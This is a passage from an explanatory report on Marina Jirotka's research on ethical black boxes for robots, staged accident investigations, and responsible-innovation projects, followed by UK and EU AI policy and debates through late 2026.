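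The experiment also had no second team working without the log. The original plan, in Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, gave investigators the log and the testimony together. The published accounts of the other mock accidents describe no such comparison. Giving another pair of investigators the same testimony without the log would have been fairly easy. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the recorder added to what good interviewing would have found.

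### The other mock accidents

Covid closed the laboratory before the team could stage its first accident, so they began online. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine finding Rose on the floor and then interviewed them as witnesses. This let the team study how people respond to a robot accident with little risk of distressing them.

In April 2022 the team piloted a version of Rose's accident in the laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and in July it staged the full event with new investigators. According to RoboTIPS (2025), both pairs of investigators correctly worked out the robot's role. In June 2023 investigators examined the case of a girl who had become unhealthily attached to a robot dog that misbehaved because of a software virus. The team staged only the investigation, partly for ethical reasons, and the investigators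 found the cause. A virus that changes a robot's behaviour might also falsify its log, and the draft standard does little to prevent that.

The investigators were less independent than the team had planned. The 2020 protocol ruled out using the project's own researchers, but Winfield (2024) reports in *New paper* that Carl Macrae, an expert on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, led the investigation in all three main simulations. Macrae had co-written both the protocol and the framework, which includes a worked solution to Rose's accident. The staged version may have had different causes, but an investigator new to the story would have made for a better test.

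### Driverless cars and human oversight

Jirotka also led RoAD (Responsible AV Data), a project that ran from April 2021 to March 2022 on what a driverless car should record so that its data is useful after an accident. The University of Oxford's *RoAD (Responsible AV Data)* lists ethical risks, legal implications and the data's legal usefulness among the project's subjects. The researchers also surveyed people in Britain about whether they would accept being recorded in or near such cars. People outside the car have the least choice about being recorded, since its sensors may capture them as they walk past.

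Jirotka wants companies to share some of what they learn about safety. In Capgemini's *The need for responsible autonomous systems*, she gives the example of a car that misses a stop sign because someone has put a sticker on the sign. She argues that the carmaker could warn other developers without giving away confidential research. Airlines have long shared safety lessons in this way, though a young company may be less willing to publicise its failures.

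RAILS, a related project, focuses on keeping autonomous systems trustworthy over the long term. A recorder that overwrites old data is better suited to sudden accidents than to gradual change. In Rose's case, the log covered 24 hours, but the damage from disinfectant had probably built up over a much longer period.

*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a 2023 study from Oxford and Bristol, finds that another safeguard, having a person supervise the machine, is harder than it sounds. One of its researchers spent five months with an English local authority that was introducing software to predict which older people were at risk of falling. The software searched care workers' notes for signs of risk, and call-centre staff phoned the people it selected to offer help.

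UK data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but the project team could not agree on what the decision was. Some members said staff made it during the phone call. Others thought passing a name to the call centre was already a decision. The team considered having a practitioner check everyone on the list, but that would not have helped people the software had wrongly left off it. Uncertainty about what counts as a decision is also a problem for the ethical black box, which logs each decision as a separate event with its own code.

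The study's other cases are driver-attention monitors and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Flight software that could move the aircraft's stabiliser was among the main causes of the crashes. They also show that having flight-recorder data does not always prevent another accident. Investigators had the data from the first crash, in October 2018, but airlines were still flying the aircraft when the second happened in March 2019.

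### The law in late 2026

In 2020 Britain had no body equipped to investigate accidents with social robots. Winfield and colleagues doubted that the regulators for care homes and workplaces had the expertise, and urged them to set up specialist branches. Until then, they wrote, people could only contact the manufacturer and hope it took the accident seriously.

Parliament has since dealt with part of this gap. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. This closely resembles the driverless-car version of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch that Winfield and Jirotka called for in 2018. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to judge the inspectors' work. The Act covers road vehicles,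 so it would not apply to a care robot like Rose's.

Recorders are also becoming part of automated cars. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes a data store that works much like an aircraft's black box. But IEEE published a standard for recorders in ordinary motor vehicles in 2004, long before the ethical black box, so their use in cars is not evidence of Jirotka's influence.

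The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and their providers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act also makes providers investigate serious incidents involving their own systems, whereas Winfield and Jirotka want independent investigators.

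The evidence that Jirotka and her colleagues tried to influence policy is stronger than the evidence that they succeeded. They presented the draft standard to policymakers at a roundtable with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. But the roundtable is weak evidence of demand from Parliament, because RoboTIPS was a partner in the event and Jirotka has sat on the group's steering committee.

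## The institute's agenda and her position on AI law

Jirotka has more control over the Responsible Technology Institute (RTI), which started in Oxford's Department of Computer Science in September 2020. The RTI calls itself an umbrella organisation for research projects on the social impact of technology. Many of these projects have their own grants and other universities lead some of them, so the institute's agenda partly reflects which grants Jirotka and her colleagues have won. Its stated mission is to bring together research that matters to universities, companies and governments, advise policymakers and encourage public discussion of responsible innovation.

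Jirotka directs the institute with Reuben Binns, who studies data protection and machine learning. Binns spent two years as an AI research fellow at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Carolyn Ten Holter, the policy lead, wrote her doctoral thesis on the responsible development of quantum computing. Lars Kunze, a roboticist, is the technical lead.

The institute is still active. In May 2026 it announced a workshop on responsible quantum technology, and its team page lists doctoral researchers who visited in early 2026. The University of Oxford's project record, *Responsible Technology Institute*, gives the institute's dates as 1 September 2020 to 30 September 2025. The end date is probably that of the original funding, though the record does not explain it.

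The Responsible Technology Institute may have fewer paid researchers than it did in April 2025, when it listed Pericle Salvini as research lead and Josimar Mendes as a research associate. Its current team page lists both as academic visitors.

### Robotics and quantum computing

The institute's robotics work follows most directly from Jirotka's own research. Her fellowship was already paying for RoboTIPS and its ethical black box when the institute started, and she also led the driverless-car project RoAD. But Kunze was principal investigator of RAILS, so colleagues set some of the direction even in robotics.

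Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. The institute's work on quantum computing has a well-documented link to Jirotka's earlier role in the Networked Quantum Information Technologies Hub (NQIT), a publicly funded research consortium where she led the work on responsible innovation. The institute's team dates its work on the subject to 2015. The demand for this work came from the national quantum programme, launched in 2014, which required every hub to include responsible innovation in its plans.

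Ten Holter has since led much of the quantum work, including a project with the consultancy EY that produced a white paper in 2024. *Towards responsible quantum computing*, which Jirotka wrote with Ten Holter, Inglesant and a fourth author, reports a 2023 survey of 38 experts, half of them academics.

Of the 38 experts, 35 agreed that thinking ahead about a technology's effects may help people prepare for them. Only 24 agreed that governance should start at the earliest possible point, 12 from industry and 12 from universities. One objector argued that governance blocks creativity. The first result is weak support for Jirotka's approach because hardly anyone would disagree with the statement. The second is more informative because it suggests experts accept early reflection more readily than early rules.

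Thirty-two of the experts also agreed that popular accounts often overstate what new technologies will do. The white paper recommends caution in predicting when large quantum computers will arrive, and fairer access to them for countries without big research programmes. It also warns against treating the field as a race between nations.

Ten Holter and colleagues point out that synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which adopted responsible innovation, have had fewer scandals than AI, where resistance to it was greater. They concede that nobody can know what would have happened without it. AI has also spread among the public much faster, which might explain the difference on its own.

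### Young people, carbon emissions and software companies

Digital Youth was a research programme on technology and young people's mental health, led by two professors at the University of Nottingham. Jirotka led one of its eight projects, on responsible innovation. According to the University of Oxford, her earlier research on children online helped shape her work on responsible innovation. That research may also have led her to Digital Youth, but the only evidence is the order of events and the overlap in subject.

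Her project studied how the programme's researchers involved young people. Members of its youth advisory group helped write the research questions, design the survey and interpret the results. Digital Youth (2025) reports that by November 2025 the team had three papers under peer review and an "emerging" framework for involving young people in mental health research.

Jirotka wrote in the same report that working with the group had improved the team's tools and interpretation, which showed how such collaboration "raises both rigour and real-world value". Several young people also praised how they were treated, and one compared it favourably with similar work for the NHS. Their comments are good evidence that they felt respected, but the claim about rigour needs more support, such as a comparison with a study that did not involve young people in this way.

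The Responsible Technology Institute's project mostly examined how researchers worked with young people, and its framework was unfinished when the programme was ending. The institute's *Digital Youth x MindTech Conference* is therefore too generous in describing its role as ensuring that evidence on digital risk becomes responsible practice.

Gordon Blair of Lancaster University led PARIS-DE, a project on the carbon emissions of digital technology. Jirotka shared responsibility with him for getting the results to companies, policymakers and educators. According to her page on the project's website, she joined because the planet's resources are limited. The project was due to run from September 2021 to August 2024, with case studies of video streaming, AI and autonomous systems.

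PARIS-DE planned an online "virtual lab" where designers could estimate a product's carbon footprint and social effects. The best-documented results are more modest and include a stall called "How green is the Cloud?" at the 2023 Glastonbury Festival and a paper on how people working on digital sustainability see their task. The paper drew on a separate British Academy award.

RAKE, which ran from December 2023 to November 2025, was closer to Jirotka's main interests. It was part of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, and aimed to build responsible innovation into how organisations develop AI. Responsible AI UK's *RAKE* names Jirotka as project lead, while the institute credits Ten Holter with leading the work. One may have held formal responsibility while the other managed the project day to day.

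The team worked for four months with delivery managers at Kainos, a digital services company with nearly 3,000 employees. The managers took a survey and attended workshops, then spent eight weeks using a set of cards in their ordinary client work. The cards cover 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions and suggested actions. The managers reported back every week and took a second survey at the end. Kainos then held its own workshops to fit the cards into its development process.

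This partly answers the objection that only publicly funded researchers take notice of responsible innovation. But Kainos was an easy test, because its senior managers already supported the idea. Responsible AI UK describes a new way of working for Kainos teams but gives no example of a product that changed. A company under more pressure to release products quickly would be a better test of Jirotka's approach, since she thinks this pressure is the main problem.

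### Commercial incentives and Amazon's money

Jirotka argues that technology companies have a financial reason to release systems before they understand the consequences. "There's this commercial drive," she says in Oxford's 2026 profile, "and we have to somehow get a grip on that." She considers persuading companies to pause one of the biggest challenges.

In the same profile she calls AI a tool and compares it to a hammer, which can kill someone or help build a house. The comparison fits awkwardly with the rest of her work because it places most of the responsibility on the user, whereas she has spent years arguing that designers should anticipate harm. A hammer also makes no decisions, unlike the autonomous systems she wants fitted with recorders. Her point about commercial incentives is more useful for policy because it concerns the people who decide when to release a system.

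Recent events offer some evidence against her view on incentives. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), peers discussed Claude Mythos, an AI model with advanced hacking abilities made by the company Anthropic. Anthropic had withheld it from the public and let the AI Security Institute, a British government body, test it. The Conservative peer Lord Young argued that this showed companies had a commercial incentive to put safety first. Labour's Lord Watson had warned earlier in the debate that a company more driven by profit might not do the same. Watson's point is stronger, because we can infer little about how competitors will behave from one careful company.

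Jirotka's institute has itself taken money from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, which gave Oxford £7 million in 2020. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University and Amazon Web Services create a test-bed for cloud-based research* (2020) quotes Jirotka as saying that her team would expand its work on the ethical black box and lay the foundations for an institute. The gift also supported other research groups and doctoral scholarships, and the announcement doesn't specify the institute's share. Jirotka later helped launch two more Amazon-funded projects in her department.

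Neither the announcement nor the institute's mission statement includes a commitment to independence from Amazon, such as a promise that the company has no say over research topics or publications. Outsiders therefore have to take the institute's independence on trust, though the omission does not mean that Amazon interfered.

The case for such funding is partly practical. It can pay for new work that no public grant covers, and researchers who want to change how companies behave need contact with them. Jirotka hoped the gift would help take responsible innovation into industry. In Amazon Science's *Amazon gift supports studies in responsible AI*, William Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that working with Amazon could strengthen his centre's research and attract talented students, though a recipient quoted on the donor's website was unlikely to criticise the gift.

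*The Bezos Bulldozer Heads to Academia* (2020), a post on the technology blog ArnoldIT, complained that Amazon was making universities dependent on its platform. Oxford's announcement partly supports this, because one aim of the wider programme was to train people who think "cloud first" when they start companies. But for an institute that studies responsibility, self-censorship is a greater danger than dependence on a cloud service. Without being asked, researchers may avoid subjects that would embarrass a donor. Amazon uses many warehouse robots, so it has a direct interest in whether the law requires robots to carry recorders.

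Jirotka has continued to criticise commercial pressure since the gift, which is mildly reassuring, but her criticism in the profile is general and does not mention Amazon. Publishing the terms of the gift would be more informative. Winfield and Jirotka's five pillars include openness about an organisation's ethical governance, and the same standard could reasonably apply to her institute.

### The New Statesman exchange

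In June 2025 the *New Statesman* asked policy experts whether Britain should have a general law on AI. Its article, *Does the UK need an AI Act?*, includes a short piece by Jirotka and Keri Grieman, a lawyer who worked on RoboTIPS. They thought the government was hesitating because it feared "hobbling a potential cash cow". This left each industry's regulator to deal with AI separately, without enough experts for all of them.

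They argue that more should be done because some problems, such as bias, discrimination, exaggerated claims, environmental damage, intellectual property and privacy, do not belong to any one industry. They also argue that delay is bad for business, because companies may not bother with a fairly small market whose rules are unclear.

They suggest a regulator as one possible answer and describe several forms it could take. It could coordinate industry bodies or act more directly, work closely with companies or keep its distance, and investigate problems cooperatively or limit itself to basic enforcement. They do not choose between these options or say whether Britain needs an AI act. The Responsible Technology Institute's *AI Governance* presents the piece as a call for a national approach, which is fair but makes it sound more definite than it is.

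The other four contributors were more specific:

| Contributor | What they wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Neff, Queen Mary University of London | A broad AI act covering transparency, accountability and automated decisions | Safeguards are fragmented, and it is unclear who is liable when AI fails |
| Beeban Kidron, House of Lords | Rules for particular uses of AI, with ordinary company and consumer law | Technology companies are dictating the terms |
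| Michael Birtwistle, Ada Lovelace Institute | Legislation that deals with present harms and reaches developers | Current rules tend to cover only those who use the systems |
| Jakob Mökander, Tony Blair Institute | Stronger sector regulators and a narrow bill on the most advanced models | One law for all uses would be a blunt tool |

Jirotka and Grieman's diagnosis is closest to Neff's, but Neff also says what the law should contain. Kidron, who has worked with Jirotka on children's rights online, rejects the idea of regulating AI as a technology.

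Much of the disagreement depends on whether existing regulators could cope if they had more money. Mökander accepts that they need more funding, technical skill and legal powers, and says the £10 million already set aside should be only a start. Jirotka and Grieman see the shortage of experts as a reason to doubt the whole approach. More money could ease the shortage, but someone would still have to decide which regulator handles a problem that crosses several industries, such as a biased model used by banks, employers and councils. Their argument for some central coordination is therefore stronger than their argument from staffing.

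The contributors also differ on where harm begins. Birtwistle thinks developers are often best placed to prevent it, so rules aimed at users come too late. Kidron and Mökander put more weight on context, because the same system can be useful in a hospital and harmful in a classroom. Both views can be true of different harms, since a developer can test a model for bias before release, but only a school can judge whether it helps children learn.

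They also disagree about how regulation affects business. Birtwistle cites the government's own market research, which found that the lack of rules was making companies less confident about adopting AI. This partly supports Jirotka and Grieman, but the research concerns companies that use AI, while Jirotka and Grieman were worried about companies staying out of Britain. They offer no evidence that any had. Their business argument also supports any clear rules, including a very weak law that would prevent little harm.

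### British policy up to December 2026

In 2024 the government promised to place binding rules on developers of the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's programme for Parliament, included no AI bill, and by the Lords debate in June the government had dropped the plan.

Lord Holmes, the Conservative who called the debate, wanted a law that would apply the same principles, such as transparency and accountability, in every sector. He asked for "clarity, consistency and coherence", which is close to what Jirotka and Grieman had wanted a year earlier. The similarity doesn't show that they influenced him, because he did not cite them and nearly everyone who wants regulation wants it to be clear.

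Most speakers wanted the government to do more. Lord Harper, another Conservative, suggested a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, without creating a new regulator. Lord Young objected that more rules would favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over small ones.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, by regulators who know their own sectors. In January, the government had written to 19 regulators to ask how they would support safe innovation with AI. Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd replied that consistency was not always the first priority and that each regulator could best apply its own legal duties. This approach works only where a regulator is equipped for it, and in 2020 none was ready for accidents with social robots.

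Pressure on the government grew in the autumn. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) identified gaps in protection and uncertainty about who is legally liable. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

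That month the government also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers go well beyond regulating AI where people use it, and they differ greatly from the general law that Neff wanted.

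On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principle he wants other countries to accept, that humans must always keep control of AI.

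Britain will seek agreement on common safeguards when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A dedicated British AI law would come later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes sense because American companies develop many of the most advanced models, and Britain alone has limited power over them. But international agreements can take years. Lord Thomas, a crossbench peer, had argued in June that Britain should start with its own principles even if it also wanted international rules.

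Jirotka and Grieman wanted clarity "sooner rather than later", but the plan means a longer wait. An agreement on human control of advanced AI would also leave out many of their concerns, including discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The sector regulators that they thought had too few AI experts would probably still handle those problems.
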